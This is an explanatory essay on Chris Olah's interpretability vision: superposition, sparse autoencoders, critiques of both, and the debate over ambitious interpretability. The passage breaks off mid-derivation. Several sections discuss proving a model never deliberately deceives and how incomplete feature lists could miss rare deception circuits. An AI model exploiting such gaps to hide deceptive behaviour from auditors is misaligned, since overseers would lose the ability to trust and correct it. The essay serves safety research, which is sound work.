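# Chris Olah's "Interpretability Dreams" and the practice of publishing research visions

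## What the essay says and the ideas it rests on

*Interpretability Dreams* is an informal essay about neural networks that Chris Olah published on 24 May 2023. He describes what researchers might be able to do with these networks if they could overcome superposition, an obstacle that was then holding up their attempts to see how the networks work inside.

Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and as of June 2026 he led its interpretability research. Before that, he spent three years at Google Brain and then ran OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Who is Chris Olah?*).

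A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds them up, and usually replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent gradually adjusts the weights, possibly billions of them, until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down a method for recognising dogs, so the people who build a network that recognises them generally can't explain how it does so.

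Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares this to working backwards from a compiled computer program. The weights are like the binary file that the machine runs, and the researcher wants something like the source code. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he pointed out that, unlike with ordinary software, nobody wrote the source code for a neural network.

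Researchers hope to find features in a network that play the role variables play in a program. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "dog snout" or "text in French". Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but more generally a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the neurons in a layer. Olah admits he has no compelling definition. He has in mind a fundamental unit of the network's computation, whatever that turns out to be, and he doesn't want to define a feature as "a property humans understand" because a network may have concepts that humans lack.

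A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out a computation. The standard examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours examining neuron by neuron (*Zoom In*, 2020). One of its neurons detects cars through incoming weights that are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and for wheels at the bottom.

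But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Neurons like this, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things, are called polysemantic, and they make circuits very hard to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections at once.

Why would training produce neurons like that? Olah and colleagues found a clue in what happens to the car detector. InceptionV1 has a clean one in a middle layer, but in the next layer the car feature is smeared across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. They took this as a way of saving neurons: as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which one was there. Superposition is the general hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap.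 (Cammarata has since changed his mind, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this early evidence.)

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer can hold only two numbers, but the network has five features to track. The two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper. Each feature has an arrow of length 1 from the centre, and the arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart, so their tips form a regular pentagon. Storing a feature means moving the point along its arrow. Reading a feature back means measuring how far the point lies in the direction of that feature's arrow. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the reading is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the arrow being read.

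When only feature 1 is active, the readout is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours (the cosine of 72°) and −0.81 for each of the two far features (the cosine of 144°). The 0.31 is interference, which makes the neighbours look slightly active when they are absent. A threshold removes it. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. A network can make up for the lost strength by lengthening the arrows a little.

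When features 1 and 3 are both on, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow, of length 0.62, that points exactly along feature 2. After the threshold, the readout shows feature 2, which is off, and neither of the features that are on. Turning on two neighbouring features doesn't cause this error. Each cell in the table gives the raw readout, then the readout after the threshold.

| Readout on | Feature 1 active | Features 1 and 2 active | Features 1 and 3 active |
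|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.31 → 0 | 1.31 → 1.00 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| Feature 3 | −0.81 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | 0.19 → 0 |
| Feature 4 | −0.81 → 0 | −1.62 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |
| Feature 5 | 0.31 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 | −0.50 → 0 |

How well this works depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five is active in half of all inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are active together in 81% of inputs and the scheme is unworkable. If each is active in 5% of inputs, that falls to about 2%, and about half of those cases produce an error. The network can then keep five features instead of two, with an error on roughly one input in a hundred.

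Small networks, at least, do learn this arrangement in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

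Language models may be a more extreme case than image models, because some of their features are much rarer. Almost any picture contains vertical edges, as Olah remarked in his talk, but his own name appears perhaps once in a hundred million words of text, or even less often. Features that rare almost never occur together by chance.

### Starting from the small parts

Olah opens the essay by saying that essentially all of its ideas had already appeared in earlier papers, and that he is mostly highlighting them by quoting the relevant passages. He warns that everything in it is "extremely speculative and uncertain" and that it may come across as a bit grandiose because he is describing what excites him. In a note at the end, he asks readers to treat the essay as something a colleague is sharing informally, possibly with mistakes.

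The research Olah describes starts with single features and weights and works upward. He grants that this is in many ways a strange decision. Researchers could instead start with the question they care about, such as whether a model is being honest, and look for the answer inside the network. But he argues, with an example, that people who search a network from the top down easily fool themselves.

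A large network contains a lot of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis, including false ones, and a top-down search will usually find some of it. For example, a researcher might correctly suspect that an image classifier contains a dog-head detector, and look for it by training a linear probe on one layer after another. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of a layer's activations, here to predict whether the picture contains a dog's head. The layer just before the real detector already has separate detectors for snouts, dog fur and eyes, and a weighted sum of those predicts dog heads very accurately. The researcher could therefore conclude that the detector is in that layer, when the network has not yet combined the parts.

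Working from small parts is slower, but it produces claims that people can check. Once you think you understand a circuit, you should be able to predict what happens when you edit its weights. Curve detectors are the most thoroughly worked-out example. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. For instance, if you rotate an image that makes one of them fire, it fires less and less as the neuron for the next orientation takes over. The weights feeding these neurons from earlier, cruder curve detectors are also laid out in the shape of a curve. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers wrote a small network by hand, using only the algorithm they believed they had found in the weights. Its artificial neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations much as those in InceptionV1 do.

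A statement about a curve circuit is very narrow, however, and nobody worries about whether a model detects curves. Olah takes from *Zoom In* the hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a whole model's behaviour down into claims about circuits, which would act as an "epistemic foundation". Researchers wouldn't always have to work at that level. Mathematicians rarely reason from the axioms of set theory, and programmers rarely think in assembly instructions, but both can return to the lowest level when they need to check something. Olah expects much of the exciting work in interpretability to consist of building abstractions on top of circuits, and he thinks the low-level research would make those abstractions trustworthy.

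### Larger structure

A large language model has millions of neurons and, if superposition is real, many more features. Even a perfect list of the features would be far too long to read. Olah hopes they are organised, since even a database with millions of entries can be understandable if you know its structure. Nearly all his evidence comes from the older work on image models. He thinks language models have similar structure and that superposition has hidden it.

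The simplest kind of organisation is the feature family, a group of features that are variations on one theme. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) catalogued many of these families in InceptionV1. The curve detectors come in ten rotated copies. Circle detectors come in different sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones later. Some colour detectors differ only in hue, and many features in the middle layers come in mirror-image pairs, such as dog snouts facing left and right. Other families are odder, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head.

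The weights follow the same pattern. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other and seem to help find the edges of objects, also come in rotated copies. From one copy to the next, the pattern of weights feeding the detector rotates by the same angle as the detector itself, so if you understand one circuit in the family, you more or less understand them all. This property is called equivariance. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set. Here g on the left rotates the image x, and g on the right moves each detector's activation to the detector for the new orientation.

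Families can be more abstract than this. A later paper on an image-and-text model found families of neurons for emotions and for famous people, and Olah points to a study of language models that found neurons for "token X in language Y", a family with two variables. He also gives a more general reason to study families. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can explore it directly, and researchers instead break it into features that they can think about one at a time. If there turn out to be too many features, the natural next step is to organize those into families in the same way.

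Families show that features have some order, but researchers still have to find it among millions of features. Olah turns to the weights for help. Some networks have layers split into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that related features tend to gather in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related features are in a single branch that holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The odds of that happening by chance are below one in 10²⁰. In the neighbouring layer, all nine detectors that separate black-and-white from colour are in a branch that holds 32 of the 256 neurons.

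Most modern networks have no such explicit branches, and Olah calls this result unsatisfying on its own. He places more emphasis on a small experiment near the end of the same paper. Voss and colleagues took the weights between the first two layers of networks without branches there, ignored their signs, and applied singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour features from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to track how fine or coarse the features were. So even without branches, the weights contained a map of related features. Olah suspects that superposition disrupts such maps in later layers, since the best way to limit interference is to overlap unrelated features.

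Universality is the hypothesis that the same features and circuits form in different networks. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in at least four image models with different designs, though Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal in *Zoom In*. In the essay, Olah says he thinks the hypothesis is likely to hold to some extent. How far it holds affects how much work researchers would have to do. If it held strongly, they could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it across models. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope, in the words of *Zoom In*, that those models "stop changing every year".

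### Links to large-scale behaviour, and help from AI

Many sciences have one community that studies a subject's large-scale behavior and another that studies its smallest parts. For example, the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and predicting when that will happen requires a theory of its molecules. Olah would like mechanistic interpretability to predict when large-scale regularities in machine learning, such as scaling laws, will stop holding. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its size and training increase.

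Olah's one example of such a connection involves induction heads. These are a type of attention head, the component of a language model that moves information from earlier words to later ones. When a word recurs, an induction head finds its previous appearance and makes the model more likely to predict whatever came next that time. If "Professor Okonkwo" appeared on page one, "Professor" on page two makes "Okonkwo" more likely. Induction heads need at least two layers, and nearly all of them form within a short window of training. The loss curve, which graphs the model's prediction error over time, has a visible bump during that window. Olah thinks induction heads probably also account for an unexplained lump in the original scaling-laws paper, at the point where the best models go from one layer to two.

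Olah then speculates that there may be many universal circuits, each of which lowers the loss by some amount when it forms, and that complex circuits can form only after the simpler ones they build on. He suggests that if someone could map which circuits depend on which, how much of the network each takes up, and how much each reduces the loss, a single theory might explain both the course of training and the scaling laws.

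Using larger structure is one way to scale interpretability to huge models. Another is to have AI systems do the interpreting, which Bills and colleagues had just tried in a paper that Olah calls an interesting proof of concept. He thinks there is a significant chance that automation will be very important, because AI progress looks exponential and interpretability may keep up only by using increasingly capable AI. As far as he can tell, automated interpretability would still need a solution to superposition.

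Still, he would rather have a version of interpretability that humans can carry out themselves. He says this is partly a matter of taste, and compares automated interpretability to the four colour theorem, which computers proved in a way no human can follow. The more serious concern is that people who use an AI to check whether AI systems are safe need grounds for trusting that AI. Olah writes that there may be clever ways around this problem, but that many of them would make interpretability likely to fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He is more positive about having AI speed up the research while humans verify the important parts.

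### The safety goal, and beauty

Towards the end Olah comes to what all this is for. People concerned with safety would like to be able to say things such as "a model will never lie" or "a model will never manipulate us". In the February talk Olah gave the general form in words: for all the situations the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X. In symbols,

∀s ∈ S: ¬D(s, X)

where S is the set of all possible situations and D(s, X) means that the model deliberately does X in situation s.

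The safety claim is about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in training. Machine learning doesn't normally produce claims of this kind. A test score is an average over examples drawn from some distribution, so a model can score very well and still behave terribly in a situation the test never sampled. The safety claim covers only deliberate failures, which makes it a little easier to establish, though Olah adds that it is very unclear how to define "deliberate".

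Nobody can run through every situation. A network's features, on the other hand, might form a finite list. So in the talk Olah recast the claim as one about features:

¬∃f ∈ F: R(f, X)

Here F is the complete set of the model's features, and R(f, X) means that feature f takes part in the model deliberately doing X, which would depend on the circuits f belongs to. The essay only sketches the idea that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate, and so a way to cover "all model behavior" in some sense. This would require solving both superposition and scale, and Olah was much more worried about superposition.

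Olah calls this goal a "north star" for his team's research at the time, and he gives it "a significant chance of not working". (The team has since turned mainly towards nearer-term safety work, as Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains.)

The last part of the essay is about beauty. Olah believes that neural networks would be worth studying even if there were fewer safety worries. He thinks gradient descent fills them with structure in much the same way that evolution, also a simple process, produced the complexity of life. He knows that many researchers instead find the success of deep learning a bit dull, since it seems to come from adding layers and computing power, and he cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes how elegant ideas keep losing to brute computation. He also expects that, while the field has no settled methods or even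 settled objects of study, researchers who follow their own taste and curiosity will gather more useful observations than they would by reasoning backward from safety goals.

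## Is superposition the main obstacle?

Olah's hopes for larger structure and for a safety guarantee depended on finding a way to undo superposition. In May 2023 his team didn't have one, and it wasn't certain that superposition was the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal notes published with the essay, describes a plan to search for features systematically, hoping either to find superposition in real models or to learn that the method was unpromising.

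Two later critics reject different parts of the diagnosis. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, mostly accepts superposition but argues in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) that a complete list of features might still fail to describe a network. Cammarata, who found the car-and-dog circuit with Olah in 2019, now thinks there was little to untangle.

### Untangling features with a second model

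Anthropic's remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few features. (The general technique is called dictionary learning.) It takes the activations x of one layer, computes a list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, like an arrow in the pentagon, and there are usually many more columns than there are numbers in x. The b terms are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

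L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ. The columns of W_d must have a fixed length. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The penalty on total strength is what separates the features. In the pentagon, a point one unit along arrow 1 could come from feature 1 at strength 1, or from features 2 and 5 at strength 1.62 each. Both rebuild the point exactly, but the first has a penalty of 1 and the second 3.24, so training favours the single feature. When features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1, though, the explanation with the lowest penalty is feature 2 at strength 0.62, which is wrong. The method therefore needs features to occur together only rarely, just as superposition does, and the notes from Anthropic list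 correlated features among the team's worries.

Researchers also have to decide how many features to look for. If they look for too many, one real feature may be split into several. The notes suggest choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the activations. Dictionary learning writes a table of activations, A, as the product SD, where S records how active each feature is on each example and D lists the features' directions. A larger D takes more information to write down, but it may allow a sparser S, which takes less. The team tried this on artificial data with a known number of features squeezed into 32 dimensions, and the total description was shortest at the true number. A similar minimum in a real model would have been good evidence that its features were real. At that stage, the team couldn't say whether it was finding the "fundamental truth" about a model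 or just a convenient way to describe it.

The first large result came that October. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, mainly through a dictionary of 4,096 features. A human rater scored neurons and features on how well they could be explained, with a maximum score of 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

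*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This time another Claude model did much of the rating, scoring from 0 to 3 how well activations fitted a feature's description. Strong activations usually fitted well and weak ones less well, a pattern that recurs in the dispute over neurons.

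### What the autoencoders lost

A dictionary can contain many readable features and still leave out much of what the network uses. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word), and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Researchers often measured the damage from an autoencoder's errors by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version and seeing how much of the model's performance survived, compared with deleting the layer's output. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 with the output deleted and to 2.4 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95% of the loss, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 is enormous for a language model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring instead how much less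 compute it would take to train a model that bad from scratch. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and reading a circuit takes several.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested whether the features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. A probe restricted to a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the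 researchers had hoped the features would help. The result contributed to DeepMind's change of strategy.

These results are consistent with superposition. The successful probe is a direction in the activations, so the information was there in the form Olah expected. The autoencoders either lost part of it or split it up unhelpfully.

### Would a complete list be enough?

Smith gives a reason why better autoencoders might not fix this. He separates a weak claim, that networks represent many things as directions, from a strong one, that they represent everything this way. He thinks the weak claim is well supported. But the plan to list every feature and check whether each is safe needs something close to the strong claim. It also needs each direction to have a meaning that people can state. Smith traces this plan to *Toy Models of Superposition* and Olah's essay.

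One of his examples is a network whose inputs are red, blue and green circles, triangles and squares. It might represent colour and shape separately, with six features. A large enough dictionary could instead learn nine, one for each combination. The training loss even favours this. If "red" and "circle" are directions of length 1 at right angles, the penalty for a red circle is 2 when the autoencoder uses both features and only 1.41 when it uses a single "red circle" feature. So a larger dictionary can be a worse description, and in the limit it could have an entry for every example.

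He also doubts that every direction would mean something on its own. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. You can understand the counter only by understanding the loop. Other knowledge may not be represented by any direction. A chess network could always move its knights correctly because of many simple heuristics spread through its circuits, without representing the rule anywhere.

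These are only possibilities, since Smith doesn't measure how much of any network works this way. He describes his essay as a case for scepticism about the strong claims, which may have few outright defenders. The results from Claude 3 Sonnet can also be read either way. A feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Olah could call that a feature family, while Smith could say that the larger dictionaries list more features without deepening our understanding of the model.

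### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. His October 2026 essay begins by revisiting the two InceptionV1 examples that had persuaded him and much of the field.

The first example is the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had relied on feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The network's training photographs contain many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in these images whether or not the neuron responded to them. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata kept the synthetic images closer to real ones and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. It turned out to detect a V shape. Fox faces, flames and fireboat spray also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

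The car-and-dog circuit matters more because Olah and colleagues had introduced superposition with it. According to 高, the "dog" neurons respond to something that faces the camera squarely and has matching left and right sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. Cammarata traced the signal onward, cutting connections along the way, and found that it fed both the car circuit and the dog circuit. If the network had been storing the car among dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover the car from that particular mixture. Cammarata reports that none does, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

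That seriously undermines the original example, but it is weaker evidence about language models, where the case for superposition depends on features far rarer than cars.

Cammarata also asked why InceptionV1's last layer had looked hopeless. He trained a network of the same size, with later design improvements, on the same images, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) identifies the new design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, paths that carry a layer's input around it unchanged. A network of that size can therefore be legible, but when he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether superposition made them messy. His evidence on that question comes from following the least legible neurons he could find as they grew during training. He saw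 them spread into neighbouring subjects instead of picking up unrelated ones.

In another experiment he cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated features to share, the 10 neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. Instead they were interpretable and detected broader features. One of them replaced ten curve detectors for different angles. The result isn't decisive, because curves appear in almost every photograph, and in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that were active all the time didn't overlap either. A fairer test would shrink a layer full of rare features.

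Cammarata would replace superposition with what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one function and develops related ones from it. In a language model, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If you saw only its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself", you would call the neuron polysemantic.

His main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, the automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. But the two projects used different models, tools and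 standards, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### Thresholds and weak activations

In a long footnote, Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks including such cases mostly adds related subjects, and he advises against reading too much into a single score.

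However, weak activations are where one would look for superposition. A feature spread over hundreds of neurons might activate each one only weakly. An audit of only the inputs that strongly activate each neuron could produce a sensible label for every neuron and still miss that feature.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), addresses this question by studying Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons sit in groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few groups for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest. They acknowledge that some are genuinely polysemantic.

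They then checked whether written descriptions of neurons could predict the neurons' activity. Given only a description, a second AI could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. DeepTech深科技 reports a harder test from Cammarata's essay. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, AI agents wrote passages that should activate the neuron and closely related ones that shouldn't. Strong activations occurred in 76% of the first kind and 11% of the second. The 76% figure excludes descriptions that the agents couldn't properly test. An explanation that passes this test clearly describes something real, but it can still miss part of what the neuron does.

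Looking at outputs further strengthens the case for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron contributes the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The autoencoder features had also done worse than a trained classifier, so this weakness is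 not specific to neurons.

The most detailed objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) took the 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with model size in all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, though only 1.4-fold in one. Clearly labelling every one of those 286,000 neurons would still not explain how the model chose its next word.

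Goodfire's test kept 7.8% of the model's active neurons, not counting one expert that is active on every token and was left intact. inneratom-ai calculates that counting that expert raises the share to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model and warns that the result may not carry over. Bushnaq's point about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9% figure, because small numbers on that scale can mean a lot of lost ability.

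The text researchers test on also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Goodfire by starting from the field's original purpose of explaining and anticipating what models do in unexpected situations. Results averaged over ordinary text can look fine even when researchers haven't examined the neurons that matter in a rare situation.

Other researchers were more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Naming a model's parts is different from explaining how they work together, so his estimate contradicts the 90% figure less directly than it seems to. Cammarata himself says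 it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Apart from the problem of thresholds, legible neurons would remove only part of the obstacle Olah described, because these neurons are all in the parts of a language model called MLP layers. The residual stream, which runs between the layers, is a total to which every layer adds its output, and it has no neurons to read. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries came from the residual stream. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, regards the MLP layers as fairly tractable already but expects the field to need other methods for the residual stream and for attention.

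### Did the hidden structure appear?

In his essay, Olah predicted that language models have feature families and universal features like those in image models, and that superposition was hiding them.

Later research has found feature families. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model has a set of features for how many characters the line already contains, each active over its own range of counts, much as each curve detector covers its own range of angles. Together, these features trace a smooth curve in the activations, so they can also be described as a single curved object. Anthropic's May 2023 notes had raised this possibility with a toy model in which features lay around a circle. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire has since found something similar in vision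 models, where a rabbit occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. These findings support Olah's view of families and Smith's view of lists, since a catalogue of separate features would divide something continuous.

Superposition can't have been hiding all of this structure, because families also show up without any untangling. Cammarata trained his improved image model at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In small versions one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for particular kinds.

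The evidence for universality is mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. But sharing features between languages within one model is weaker evidence than finding the same features in different models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), by Paulo and Belrose, trained autoencoders on the same activations from one Llama model, changing only the random starting point. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% matched. If two dictionaries of one network disagree that much, a periodic table of features for all networks is a long way off. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee and colleagues, found little universality among neurons either. It compared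 five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, and only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could describe every neuron in one layer of a language model, then replace the layer's real activations, including weak ones, with those the descriptions predict. They could do the same with the features of a sparse autoencoder, allowing both sets of descriptions the same total length. They would measure the damage in lost compute, as Bushnaq proposed, on both ordinary text and unusual prompts.

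If the neuron descriptions kept the model working, Cammarata would be right about that layer, and it wouldn't need to be untangled first. If they failed and the feature descriptions succeeded, Olah's diagnosis would be much more plausible, especially if someone also found that later neurons extract those features from mixtures. If both left a gap that longer lists didn't close, Smith's warning would apply.

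Tigges and colleagues have run a small version of this. They switched off one neuron at a time and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron was firing strongly. Replacing a whole layer would be much harder because the errors could add up. It would also need labels that pass independent checks, and inneratom-ai has announced a study to test the 90% figure.

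## Should researchers aim to understand the whole network?

Olah's idea that a complete list of features might support a safety guarantee goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues called it the most promising path they could see. Researchers would go through all of a model's features and establish that it has no circuits of certain kinds, such as ones for deliberately deceiving people. The list might also help with "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody has thought to test for.

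Researchers now use the term "ambitious interpretability" for the attempt to understand a network fully, from its parts upward. "Pragmatic interpretability" means using whatever understanding is available to work on current safety problems and measuring the results. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced that their team had moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the older aim. Anthropic's team has since made a move similar to DeepMind's.

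### From a list of features to a guarantee

The simplest version of Elhage and colleagues' argument requires a model to have no "deceptive behaviour" feature. They noticed that a capable model can't be expected to meet this requirement, since a model trained on novels and court reports needs some way to represent deception. They suggested a subtler claim, that no such feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z, which might be the circuits that determine what the model tells its user.

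The best-known criticism of this plan came a few months after Olah's essay. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called it "doomed from the start". If a feature seems to represent a gun, he asked, is the model dangerous, or can it just recognise guns? Segerie read the safety goal in *Interpretability Dreams* as the same plan with circuits in place of features. Switching to circuits does solve the gun problem, because a circuit shows what the model does with the feature. But for the argument to work, the list must still be complete, its labels must be right, whatever it leaves out must be harmless, and someone must define "deliberately deceive" in terms of features and circuits.

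Completeness is hard even to check. Bushnaq has pointed out that an autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The autoencoder is also likely to miss important features. A feature that is active once in a hundred million words adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it, and a circuit for a rare act of deception could consist of features like that. Still, an auditor might need to recognise only one or two parts of a circuit to become suspicious, and if the list missed 1% of features at random, it would practically never miss all ten features of a circuit. But the misses wouldn't be random, because the autoencoder is more likely to miss rare features, so it could miss every part of a circuit made of them.

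If Cammarata is right that neurons are already the parts of the network that people can understand, this step becomes much easier, because the number of neurons is known. Elhage and colleagues made the same point about networks without superposition. This step would still cover only the MLP layers.

Wrong labels are a separate problem. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, so if 99.9% of the labels were right, about 34,000 would be wrong. A label can also fit a feature's behaviour on ordinary text but fail on the strange inputs that a safety claim is about. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues had already warned that studying a network on only a narrow range of inputs was unlikely to support claims about safety. The approach was tempting because features that often occurred together in their toy models tended to sit at right angles to each other, so they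 would interfere little within that range.

Then there is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild:

e = x − x̂

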